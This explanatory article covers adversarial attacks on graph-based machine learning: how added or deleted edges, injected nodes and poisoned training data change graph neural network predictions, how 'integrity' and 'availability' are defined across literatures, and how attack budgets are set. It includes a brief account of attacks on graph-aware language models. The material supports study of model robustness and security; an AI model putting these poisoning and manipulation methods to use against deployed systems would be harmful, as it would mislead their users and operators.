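# Integrity and availability attacks on graph-based machine learning

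## How models learn from graphs and where they can be attacked

Graph-based machine learning applies statistical models to data that form a network, such as people joined by friendships or papers joined by citations. These models predict something about one member of the network partly from the members around it. This usually improves the predictions, but it also lets an attacker change predictions about other people by adding or deleting a few connections or registering a few new accounts. Graph researchers call an attack an integrity attack if it aims to change one chosen prediction or a small set of them, and an availability attack if it aims to lower the model's quality over a whole test set. Both terms come from computer security, where they had somewhat different meanings.

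### Nodes, edges and two tasks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The adjacency matrix, A, records the edges in a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. When edges have no direction, as with mutual friendships, the table is symmetric about its diagonal. An attacker who changes the graph's structure adds or deletes edges by choosing which entries of A to flip between 0 and 1. Many graphs also have a feature matrix, X, with one row of numbers describing each node, such as a user's age or the words in a document.

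Cora is a citation network that serves as a standard test case. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features per paper and seven classes. Nearly all of its adjacency matrix is zeros. About 3.66 million pairs of papers have no link, so an attacker has some 670 times as many possible edges to add as to delete.

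In node classification, the model starts from the classes of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. Kipf and Welling gave their model 20 labelled papers per class on Cora, 140 in all. In link prediction, the model scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be connected, or to become connected later. Friend recommendation on social networks is the obvious use. Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, describe such a system at the Russian company VK, on a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. (Strictly speaking, it predicts whether a user will accept a suggested friend, which is a slightly easier question than which friendships will form unprompted.)

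### How one edge reaches nodes it does not touch

A graph neural network gives each node a vector, which is a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates it by mixing in the vectors of the node's neighbours. As Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains, after k rounds a node's vector carries information from nodes up to k steps away. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple version with two rounds:

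Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

In the formula, Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. Each nonzero entry is then set to 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one, which keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating the sums. Multiplying X by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The weights in W₁ turn these sums into new features, and σ is usually the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second multiplication by Â combines neighbours' features again, W₂ produces one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ until the labelled nodes get high probabilities for their correct classes.

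A graph of three papers shows what an attacker can do with this. Suppose an edge joins papers a and b, and paper c is connected to neither. Two features count the words "neuron" and "protein". Paper a contains "neuron" once, c contains "protein" three times, and b contains neither word. Let W₁ and W₂ leave all numbers unchanged, so that the first number is the score for neuroscience and the second is the score for biochemistry. Before the attack, every weight between a and b is 1/2, and a gets scores of 0.5 and 0, which softmax turns into a 62% probability of neuroscience.

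Now the attacker adds an edge between b and c. In the first round, c's features are added to b's with a weight of 1/√6, about 0.41, which raises b's second number from 0 to 1.22. In the second round, b's numbers are added to those of paper a, again with a weight of 0.41. Paper a ends up with 0.42 for neuroscience and 0.50 for biochemistry, so its prediction changes to biochemistry, although the attacker did not change its words or links.

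With two rounds, c's words reach only papers within two steps of c. The scores of a paper three steps away could still shift a little, because the new edge raises b's neighbour count and so changes the weights around b. Scores further away don't change as long as W₁ and W₂ stay fixed. In *EvA*, a paper on attacks by evolutionary search, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) call the region that can influence a node its receptive field. They confine their search to this region because edits elsewhere waste the attacker's budget.

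Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that using a graph could make a model harder or easier to fool, since a prediction based on many nodes might be more robust than one based on a single record, but manipulating one node might also affect many others. These models rely heavily on edges. In a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignored the graph reached an accuracy of 55.9%, while a two-layer GCN reached 79.8%. That 24-point gain comes from the edges, and an attacker who controls them can more than cancel it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that a few edits can make a graph model perform worse than one that never used the graph. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of credit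 scoring, where a fraudster would have a motive to fake connections to customers with good credit.

### Node embeddings and the score of a pair

Link prediction assigns a number to a pair of nodes, usually by using node embeddings, which are vectors learned from each node's position in the graph. Nodes with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Many embedding methods need no labels. DeepWalk takes random walks along the edges, treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and applies a method built for learning word vectors. DeepWalk and the related method LINE are equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from A. The inner layers of a graph neural network can also supply the vectors, as they do at VK.

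The score of a pair is the similarity of its two vectors, normally their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a user with the vector (0.6, 0.8), an account at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while an account at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. These vectors have length 1, so their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) scores links this way. VK's system uses a variant in which each user has two vectors, one for receiving recommendations and one for being recommended. At Snapchat, according to *GiGL* (2025), searching for the nearest vectors in the embedding space has become the largest source of candidates for friend recommendation.

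A node's vector is used to score every pair that includes that node. An attacker who shifts one user's vector to change one score therefore changes that user's scores with everybody else, and usually shifts some neighbours' vectors as well. Utushkin and colleagues note that a single new friendship can alter many embeddings, and that VK periodically recomputes the embeddings of a large set of active users rather than trying to trace these effects as they happen.

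### Poisoning and evasion

A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so that the model learns from the altered graph. An evasion attack changes the input of a model that has already been trained and stays fixed. Jin and colleagues write both as a single problem, in which the attacker looks for an altered graph that makes the model's predictions as wrong as possible, given weights trained on some graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the clean graph and poisoning if it is the altered graph.

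Poisoning is harder to compute because each edit the attacker considers would change the trained weights, and finding the new weights requires retraining the model. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) mentions two ways around this. The attacker can reuse edits that work against a fixed model, hoping they still work after retraining, or treat the training steps as part of the calculation and differentiate through them. But because all nodes share W₁ and W₂, a poisoning edit that changes what the model learns from one labelled node can affect predictions anywhere in the graph, not only within two steps as in the three-paper example.

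In methods like DeepWalk, training produces the embeddings directly, so altering the graph has no effect until someone reruns the training. Sun and colleagues therefore treat their attack as poisoning. A deployed recommender can be vulnerable to both poisoning and evasion. VK refreshes its embeddings with a fixed model and also periodically retrains that model from scratch, so a fake friendship could act as evasion at the next refresh and as poisoning at the next retraining.

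The distinction is less clear in transductive learning, the setting for which Cora and many other benchmarks were designed. The full graph, including the test nodes, is available during training, and only some of the labels are missing. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still defines the task this way. On Cora, Kipf and Welling used 140 labels for training, along with the feature vectors of all 2,708 papers and the links among them. If an attacker adds an edge next to a test node before training, that edge becomes part of the training data, whatever the attacker intended. Zügner and colleagues concluded that attacks on test data are also poisoning attacks in this setting, and that assuming a fixed model is unrealistic.

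*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different problem with evasion tests in the transductive setting. If the model has access to every test node during training and only the attack changes the graph afterwards, the defender can store the clean graph and use it for every prediction. This defence is perfect and loses no accuracy, but it is useless for a network that grows. The paper proves this formally, then shows that a flexible model, trained as earlier work on defences had recommended, came close to doing the same thing by memorising. The proposed remedy is inductive learning, in which the test nodes are absent during training and arrive later. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid the transductive setting for the same reason, and *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) also pairs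 evasion with inductive training. Both objections seem right, so transductive benchmarks are poor tests of evasion, though they remain reasonable tests of poisoning.

How much retraining the model changes the misclassification rate depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed one edit per target node and tested each altered graph on the already trained model and again after retraining. With Nettack, the attack method of Zügner and colleagues, the fixed GCN misclassified 29.6% of the targets on Cora and the retrained GCN 33.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%. With a different method, PR-BCD, retraining barely changed the rate on Citeseer (34.5% and 34.3%). Some of the increase under Nettack may not be due to poisoning, because the 50 targets in each run were nodes that the first model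 had classified correctly, ten of them only narrowly, and a retrained model can misclassify a few of those without any attack.

### Average precision

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is enough for judging node classification. A link predictor produces a ranking, and the common score for that is average precision (AP). The tester takes a set of pairs, some truly linked and some not, and sorts them by the model's score. At each true pair, going down the list, the precision is the share of true pairs among all pairs up to and including that rank. AP is the mean of these precisions. Here is a ranking of four pairs, two of them true:

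| Rank | Truly linked? | True pairs so far | Precision, taken at true pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 1 of 2 | – |
| 3 | yes | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | no | 2 of 4 | – |

AP is (1 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.83. If the two true pairs had ranked first and second, AP would have been 1. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a model reaches this maximum when every true pair ranks above every false one.

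A random ranking scores about 0.5 when true and false pairs are equally numerous, provided the list is long. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived the exact expected value. For a complete ranking of N pairs, of which m are true, it comes to

(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H(N) · (N − m)/(N(N − 1)), where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For 2,000 pairs, half of them true, this gives 0.502. For the four pairs in the table, it gives 0.68, so a score of 0.83 on such a short list is not very impressive.

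The figure of 0.5 also depends on how the tester picks the pairs. In a long list, a random ranking scores roughly the share of true pairs. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, confirmed this by simulation on lists of 10,000 items, with 20% and with 80% positives. Sun and colleagues sample as many false pairs as true ones, so their random score is near 0.5. It would be below 0.002 over all possible pairs of papers in Cora, because only about one pair in 675 has a link. An attacker can also force the score below 0.5. If every false pair in a long balanced list ranks above every true one, AP falls to about 0.31.

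### Two attackers on one social network

Sun and colleagues illustrate both goals with a social network. Suppose the network recommends friends by comparing embeddings. One attacker runs a scam account and wants the network to recommend it to a particular retired teacher. This is an integrity attack on a single pair, the teacher and the scam account. The scammer has to raise that pair's score above the scores of the accounts now on the teacher's recommendation list, perhaps by befriending the teacher's friends. The scammer doesn't care about other users' recommendations, except that visible damage to them might get the account caught.

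The other attacker, who mounts an availability attack, wants people to give up on the recommendations altogether and does not care which users get bad ones. The attack succeeds when, across the whole network, people who know each other score no higher than strangers, so the attacker has to place a limited number of edits where they disturb the most pairs.

AP over a test set can drop sharply under the second attack but barely changes under the first. If 2,000 pairs, half of them true, are ranked perfectly and the scammer then moves the false pair of teacher and scam account to the top, AP drops from 1 to about 0.994. The second attacker could lower AP to 0.5 without the scam account ever appearing on the teacher's list.

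## What integrity and availability mean, and how graph research changed the terms

In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without permission, and availability means that legitimate users can use them. Researchers working on spam filters and intrusion detectors adapted the terms to machine learning in the 2000s. Graph researchers adopted them about a decade later but defined them differently, so the same attack can be called an integrity attack in one literature and an availability attack in the other.

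### Three axes for attacks on a filter

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, set out the older definitions. They consider a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and benign, with harmful as the positive class. A false positive is therefore a benign input that the classifier blocks, such as an invoice in the spam folder, and a false negative is a harmful input that gets through. They describe every attack by its position on three axes:

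- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained classifier already makes. These correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the classifier, which means false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives.
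- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues regard all three axes as spectrums, this one especially.

The axes are independent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues also model each attack as a game in which every combination of input, true label and predicted label has a loss for the defender. Influence determines the attacker's possible moves, because a causative attacker can tamper with the training data as well as the test data. Security violation determines which errors carry high losses, false negatives in an integrity attack and false positives in an availability attack, and specificity determines whether those losses fall on a few inputs or on many. For instance, a virus author wants false negatives, while a merchant who wants an intrusion detector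 to block the traffic to a competitor's web shop wants false positives.

Here are the eight classes for a spam filter, with integrity and availability in the older sense:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to miss one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to miss any of several spam messages | Train the filter to block much of the normal mail |
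| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that contain the same words in another order. A filter that counts words and ignores their order treats the two the same, so after retraining on the harmless messages it lets the pitch through. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words that are already strong signs of spam, such as "Viagra".

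In a causative availability attack, the attacker instead sends spam padded with ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. An exploratory integrity attack doesn't require the filter to be retrained, since the spammer only respells or replaces the words that identify the message as spam.

In the exploratory availability attack, a spammer sends a large campaign with the victim's address as the sender. The victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, vacation replies and angry responses, and finding real mail among them becomes impractical. None of these replies is spam, so the filter may have made no mistakes. Barreno and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many pictures to a filter that analyses images, because the analysis is slow. In the older sense, an availability attack could therefore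 cause loss of service without causing any wrong predictions.

"Indiscriminate" has two meanings in this scheme. It can mean that any one success is enough, as when a spammer has many versions of a message and needs only one to get through. This is easier than getting a particular message through, because the spammer can use whichever version works. It can also mean causing as many failures as possible, as when an attacker wants normal mail blocked, which is usually harder than causing one failure. Graph researchers kept only this second meaning.

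### From harmful input to chosen predictions

The definitions had already changed before they reached graphs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, studied recommender systems that predict how each user would rate each item. The known ratings fill a small part of a table of users and items, and the system estimates the rest. The attacker registers fake users, each of whom may rate a limited number of items, and chooses their ratings to maximise one of two quantities:

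availability: Σ (M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ)², summed over the user–item pairs with no known rating

integrity: Σ w(j) M̂ᵢⱼ, summed over all users i and over the items j that interest the attacker

M̄ᵢⱼ is the rating the system would have predicted for user i and item j without the attack, and M̂ᵢⱼ is its prediction after the attack. The attacker gives item j a positive weight w(j) to promote it and a negative weight to demote it. A film producer is an integrity attacker here whether he promotes his own film or demotes a rival's. For Barreno and colleagues, demoting the rival's film would have been closer to the merchant's attack on a competing web shop, which is an availability attack.

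Neither formula refers to harmful or benign inputs, or even to correct ratings. If a user would really give a film 4 stars and an attack moves the system's prediction from 3 to 4, the availability attacker's total goes up by 1 even though the prediction has improved. This is a strange way to measure damage, but in practice large, random-looking changes to a reasonably good recommender will mostly make it worse.

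Li and colleagues also defined a hybrid attack, which maximises μ₁ times the availability quantity plus μ₂ times the integrity quantity. A negative μ₁ describes an attacker who wants to promote an item while disturbing other recommendations as little as possible, to avoid detection. Suppose one set of fake users raises a film's total predicted rating by 6 and causes a total squared change of 10, and another raises it by 5 and causes a change of 2. With μ₂ = 1 and μ₁ = 0, the attacker prefers the first set. With μ₁ = −0.5, the first set scores 6 − 5 = 1 and the second scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the attacker prefers the second. The scammer on the social network would also prefer an attack with fewer side effects, to avoid detection.

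The 2018 paper by Sun and colleagues, which Bo Li also co-authored, brought the two terms to node embeddings. In it, an integrity attack raises or lowers the similarity score of one target pair of nodes. An availability attack lowers average precision over a test set of linked and unlinked pairs. Average precision measures damage better than the recommender metric did, because it compares the model's ranking with the true links rather than with the model's earlier output. The integrity goal also became narrower, going from one film's predicted ratings for all users to the score of a single pair. Sun and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect attacks only for the integrity goal, since an attack on a whole test set has no single target pair to avoid.

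The older sense doesn't carry over to link prediction because neither "linked" nor "not linked" is the harmful class. Which error counts as letting something harmful through depends on how people use the predictions. In friend recommendation, it seems reasonable to count a false link as harmful input. The scammer who gets recommended to the teacher then mounts an integrity attack in the older sense, and somebody who hides a real friendship mounts an availability attack. If police use link prediction to find a suspect's associates, the person who wants to hide a true link is in the position of the virus author, and a false link implicates an innocent person, much as a false alarm does. Sun and colleagues avoid this choice by treating attacks in both directions as integrity attacks.

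Other graph tasks have more than two classes, and Barreno and colleagues left multi-class and real-valued outputs to future work. If an attacker changes a model's prediction for a paper in Cora from one of the dataset's seven classes to another, the model has neither let the paper through nor blocked it.

Availability in the graph sense doesn't separate the two kinds of error either. Average precision depends only on the order of the pairs, and when a false pair ranks above a true one, the false pair is too high and the true pair is too low. The graph terms therefore mostly describe specificity, regardless of which kind of error the attacker causes.

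Measures of total error had blurred the older distinction long before that. Barreno and colleagues discuss a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li, under which an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate as low as ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the examples. Because the theorem concerns total error, Barreno and colleagues had to list it under both integrity and availability, and as both targeted and indiscriminate.

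### Fraud detection, where the two senses disagree

Some graph models do have a harmful class. An online marketplace might use a graph of accounts and payments to classify each account as honest or fraudulent. Both sets of definitions then apply, with different results. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fraudulent. If the model catches 45 of those and wrongly flags 10 honest accounts, its accuracy is (45 + 940)/1,000, or 98.5%.

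Suppose 20 of the caught accounts belong to one fraud ring, which succeeds if any one of them passes. This is an indiscriminate integrity attack in the older sense, like the spammer with many versions of a message, but it fits neither of the graph terms well. A test for availability attacks would barely register the ring's success, because one more accepted account lowers accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.4%. A test for integrity attacks usually fixes each target before the attack starts and measures the share of attacks that succeed. If an attack within the budget has a 10% chance of working on each of the ring's accounts, the test gives a success rate of 10%. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 accounts can pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

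That calculation makes assumptions that favor the ring. The ring's accounts are probably linked, so their outcomes would be correlated and the true chance could be well below 88%. The ring also has to find out which account is weak without using its whole budget on the wrong ones, perhaps by rehearsing the attack on a copy of the model. Still, a tester could model the ring fairly easily by giving the attacker a list of candidate accounts and counting a success if any of them passes.

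A seller who wants the marketplace to block an honest competitor might link the competitor's account to fake accounts that look fraudulent. In the older sense, this is a targeted availability attack, but in the graph sense it is an integrity attack, just like an attack that gets one fraudster accepted. Barreno and colleagues describe a real targeted availability attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends packets that resemble a chosen service's normal traffic, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks this traffic.

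Combining the results of these two attacks can hide a weakness. If a tester tries to get 50 fraudulent accounts accepted and succeeds with 60% of them, then tries to get 50 honest accounts flagged and succeeds with 10%, the combined success rate is 35%. The marketplace can't tell from this figure whether to worry more about fraud or about blocked sellers. It needs both rates, because the two errors cause different harms to different people.

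The same problem affects attacks on the whole model. If an attacker gets all 50 fraudulent accounts accepted while the model treats honest accounts exactly as before, the model classifies 940 accounts correctly, an accuracy of 94.0%. If another attacker leaves fraud detection alone but gets 45 more honest accounts flagged, accuracy is again 94.0%. Graph researchers would call both availability attacks and report the same loss of 4.5 percentage points, but in the older sense the first is an integrity attack and only the second is an availability attack.

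### NIST's definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy to give researchers in machine learning and cybersecurity a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models mainly by which of three properties the attacker violates: availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack interferes with other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An integrity attack makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model.

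For poisoning, this scheme is close to the graph sense. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, and they class targeted poisoning, which changes predictions for a few chosen inputs, as an integrity attack. They also put backdoor poisoning under integrity. It trains the model to misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger, so it can affect as many inputs as the attacker can add the trigger to. Their section on targeted poisoning includes attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, but they give no group size above which such an attack would count as an availability attack.

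Vassilev and colleagues include energy-latency attacks under availability. The attacker sends queries that make a model respond slowly and use far more energy. Including these attacks fits the older sense of availability, in which slow image processing could hold up the mail, but the definitions of Sun and colleagues don't cover them. For example, a friend recommender that takes ten minutes to answer could be useless even if its average precision is unchanged.

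NIST's previous edition, published in January 2024, defined an availability attack as "an indiscriminate attack against ML" that tries to break down the model's performance. That definition was closer to how graph research uses the term, although the edition already listed energy-latency attacks as availability attacks. The 2025 definition fits slow responses better but fits fast, wrong answers less well, because it covers wrong answers only if "reliable access" is read rather broadly.

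The 2025 edition doesn't apply either of the other senses consistently. Its example of availability poisoning is an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems. The attacker imitates faulty sensors during training so that the detector later misses real attacks. Missed attacks are false negatives, so Barreno and colleagues would have called this an integrity attack. NIST's index also lists evasion only under integrity, even though an attacker who lowers a trained graph model's accuracy across the whole test set, without changing its training data, mounts an availability attack in the graph sense.

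The index also lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, under both availability and integrity. This is sensible, because the restriction on labels says nothing about the goal. (Since June 2025, the publication page of Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, which contains most of this index, so some entries may change.)

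### One method, several aims

Some authors use "integrity" for almost any attack on a model. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested language models that receive a graph as part of their input. They write that both poisoning and evasion attacks undermine "model integrity", and they describe the attacker's goal as a higher overall misclassification rate. Sun and colleagues would call that an availability attack. The wording is defensible because any unauthorised change to a graph violates its integrity in the general security sense, but a reader searching for integrity attacks in the graph sense will find experiments on overall misclassification instead.

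The experiments mix the two goals as well. Olatunji and colleagues used Nettack, which changes the prediction for one chosen node, and Metattack, which lowers accuracy across the graph. To compare them, they ran Nettack against one node after another and combined the results. On Cora, evasion attacks reduced the accuracy of a model called LLaGA from 0.89 to 0.55 with Nettack and to 0.44 with Metattack. They conclude that Metattack is generally the stronger of the two. It may well be stronger at lowering overall accuracy, which is what they measured and what it was designed to do. But a drop in overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often Nettack would succeed against one particular node.

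Poisoning can also help an attacker infer private links, whether or not it makes any prediction wrong. *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. Federated learning lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains on its own patients' records and sends the resulting weights to a server, which combines them. Some patients may have links to patients at other hospitals, and no single hospital can see those links. The attacker controls one hospital and wants to know whether patient u is linked to patient v, for example because they are relatives.

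The attack happens when training is nearly complete. The attacker poisons u's record, either by giving it a false label or by manipulating the training updates so that the model's error on u grows. The hospital trains on the poisoned record and uploads its weights. After the server combines all the weights, the attacker queries the shared model about v and compares the output with the one from before the poisoning. A noticeable change suggests that u and v are linked, because the effect of poisoning u spreads along its links.

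The example of the three papers a, b and c works the same way. Adding an edge between b and c changed the scores of a only because a had a link to b. An attacker who could see the scores but not that link could have added the edge to find out whether the link existed.

A change in a's scores does not prove a link, because the scores would also have changed if a had been two steps from the disturbed node instead of one, and shared weights pass a little of the disturbance to every node. Yang and colleagues rely on these other changes being much smaller than those a direct link causes. The difference seems to have been large enough in one test on Citeseer, where the version of the attack that manipulates training updates found 92% of the real links, and 91% of the links it reported were real.

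This attack doesn't fit NIST's index for predictive models, which lists data poisoning under availability and several kinds of poisoning under integrity, but none under privacy. A hospital that found the false label on u could not tell from the label alone whether the attacker wanted to change a prediction for u, damage the shared model or find u's relatives.

### How the terms line up

Graph researchers also use "local" for attacks on one or a few nodes or links, and "global" for attacks on the whole test set. Most graph papers treat targeted attacks as local integrity attacks, and untargeted attacks as global availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" differently for evasion attacks on images. They call an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. An attack that pushes one chosen node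 into any wrong class is therefore targeted in the graph sense but untargeted in the image sense.

In the table below, ≠ marks a term that differs from the usual pairing or from the graph sense. In the last column, false links, spam and fraudsters are assumed to be harmful, and real friendships are assumed to be benign.

| Attacker's aim | Targeted or untargeted | Local or global | Graph sense | Older sense of Barreno and colleagues |
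|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a scam account recommended to one chosen user | Targeted | Local | Integrity | Integrity, targeted |
| Hide one real friendship | Targeted | Local | Integrity | ≠ Availability, targeted |
| Get one honest seller flagged as a fraudster | Targeted | Local | Integrity | ≠ Availability, targeted |
| Get any one account of a fraud ring accepted | ≠ Unclear, as the ring has no fixed target | Local | ≠ Integrity at best | Integrity, ≠ indiscriminate |
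| Move one chosen paper to any wrong class | ≠ Targeted by node, untargeted by class | Local | Integrity | ≠ Undefined for more than two classes |
| Get as many fraudsters as possible accepted | Untargeted | Global | Availability | ≠ Integrity, indiscriminate |
| Lower average precision over a whole test set | Untargeted | Global | Availability | ≠ Integrity and availability, indiscriminate |
| Slow the model down with costly inputs | ≠ Neither | ≠ Neither | ≠ Neither | Availability |
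| Learn whether two patients have a link | Targeted | Local | ≠ Neither (privacy) | ≠ Neither |

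## What the attacker is allowed to change

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker with no limits could defeat a graph model by replacing the whole graph, so a success rate means little unless we know what changes were allowed. The limits define a set of permitted graphs, and the attacker may turn the original graph into any graph in that set.

### Budget, controlled nodes and access

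Zügner and colleagues defined such a set for attacks on a single node. The attacker controls a set of nodes, C, and turns the matrices A and X into A′ and X′. Every changed edge must have at least one end in C, and every changed feature must belong to a node in C. The number of changes must also stay within the budget Δ:

Σ |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| (over pairs u < v) + Σ |X′ᵤᵢ − Xᵤᵢ| (over nodes u and features i) ≤ Δ

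An undirected edge appears twice in A, and the condition u < v makes it count once. With Δ = 5, the attacker could add three edges, delete one and insert one word.

In a direct attack, C contains only the target. In an indirect (influencer) attack, C excludes the target, and the experiments used five of the target's neighbours, chosen at random. Read literally, the rule about edge ends still lets the attacker delete the edge between one of these neighbours and the target, which is a direct edit. A fully indirect attack also needs a rule that forbids changes to any edge touching the target.

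Link prediction needs another rule, which is that the attacker must not edit the target pair itself. If the scammer could add an edge between his account and the retired teacher's, the two would be friends, and a model that predicted a link between them would be correct.

Even with a small budget, an attacker can produce a huge number of different graphs. Zügner and colleagues count 2,810 papers in the largest connected part of Cora-ML, a citation network of machine-learning papers. In a direct attack on one paper, the attacker can add or remove its link to any of the other 2,809. There are about 1.45 quadrillion ways to choose five of these changes.

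### Adding, deleting, editing and injecting

The budget formula counts all changes equally, but they differ in their effects and in the access they require. Deleting an edge removes evidence, and the attacker soon runs out of edges to delete, since a paper with three links can lose only three. Adding an edge can bring in evidence from anywhere in the graph, as when one new edge changed the class of paper a in the three-paper example. On a social network, either friend can usually end a friendship, but both must agree to start one.

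Changing a node's features, such as adding a word to a paper, generally requires control of the node. In tests by Zügner and colleagues, feature changes affected the model's scores less than edge changes did.

In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes instead of altering existing ones. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an attack in which the altered graph keeps every original node and edge and has at least one new node. The attacker can choose any features for the new nodes.

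Injection budgets usually limit the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have, so they don't convert directly into Δ. An injected paper with one edge and 30 words chosen by the attacker counts as one node and one edge. Adding the same edge and words to an existing paper would count as 31 edits under the formula above.

### How many edits each goal gets

Integrity budgets usually depend on the target's degree, which is its number of edges. Zügner and colleagues allowed Δ = d + 2 edits against a target of degree d, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. Availability budgets are usually a percentage ε of the graph's m edges, so Δ = ⌊εm⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. On Cora-ML, with m = 7,981, the two rules give these budgets:

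| Goal | Rule | Budget Δ | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, target with 1 link | d + 2 | 3 | 0.04% |
| Integrity, target with 6 links | d + 2 | 8 | 0.10% |
| Availability | 1% of edges | 79 | 1% |
| Availability | 5% of edges | 399 | 5% |
| Availability | 25% of edges | 1,995 | 25% |

The integrity budgets always exceed the target's number of links, though they are tiny compared with the whole graph. The availability attacker with 399 edits has a far larger total budget but far fewer edits for each node under attack, since the 798 ends of those edits average 0.28 per paper.

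Published budgets are easy to misread by a factor of two. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch et al.) states that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, over 100 times the average degree of 5.68. That figure counts every edge twice. The paper's budget formula halves the sum of the degrees and gives 399 changes, about 70 times the average degree, which still supports the paper's point. The formula also sums only over the nodes under attack. The paper's tests attacked 10% of the nodes, so if those had typical degrees, a 5% budget allowed about 40 changes.

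Published edge counts for Cora also differ. Kipf and Welling gave 5,429 links. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) counts 5,278 edges, probably because some papers cite each other and each such pair becomes one undirected edge. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) lists 10,556, exactly twice that number. A "5% budget on Cora" could therefore mean 271, 263 or 527 edits, depending on which count the tester used.

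### Limits for each node

A total budget doesn't restrict where the edits go. Replacing both links of a paper that has only two takes four edits, two deletions and two additions. With 399 edits, an attacker could do this to 99 papers, even if no edit served two targets. According to Gosch and colleagues, most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. When they attacked a GCN on this graph with only a total budget, most of the papers whose predictions changed had received more edits than they had links.

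To fix this, they also limit the number of edits at each node i, normally to ⌊dᵢ/2⌋. An edit counts toward the limits of both its endpoints. The attack, LR-BCD, ranks candidate edits by how much they seem to help and goes down the list, accepting only those that stay within the total budget and both nodes' limits. Per-node limits were already common in attacks on a single node, but Gosch and colleagues report that no earlier attack on many nodes at once had used them.

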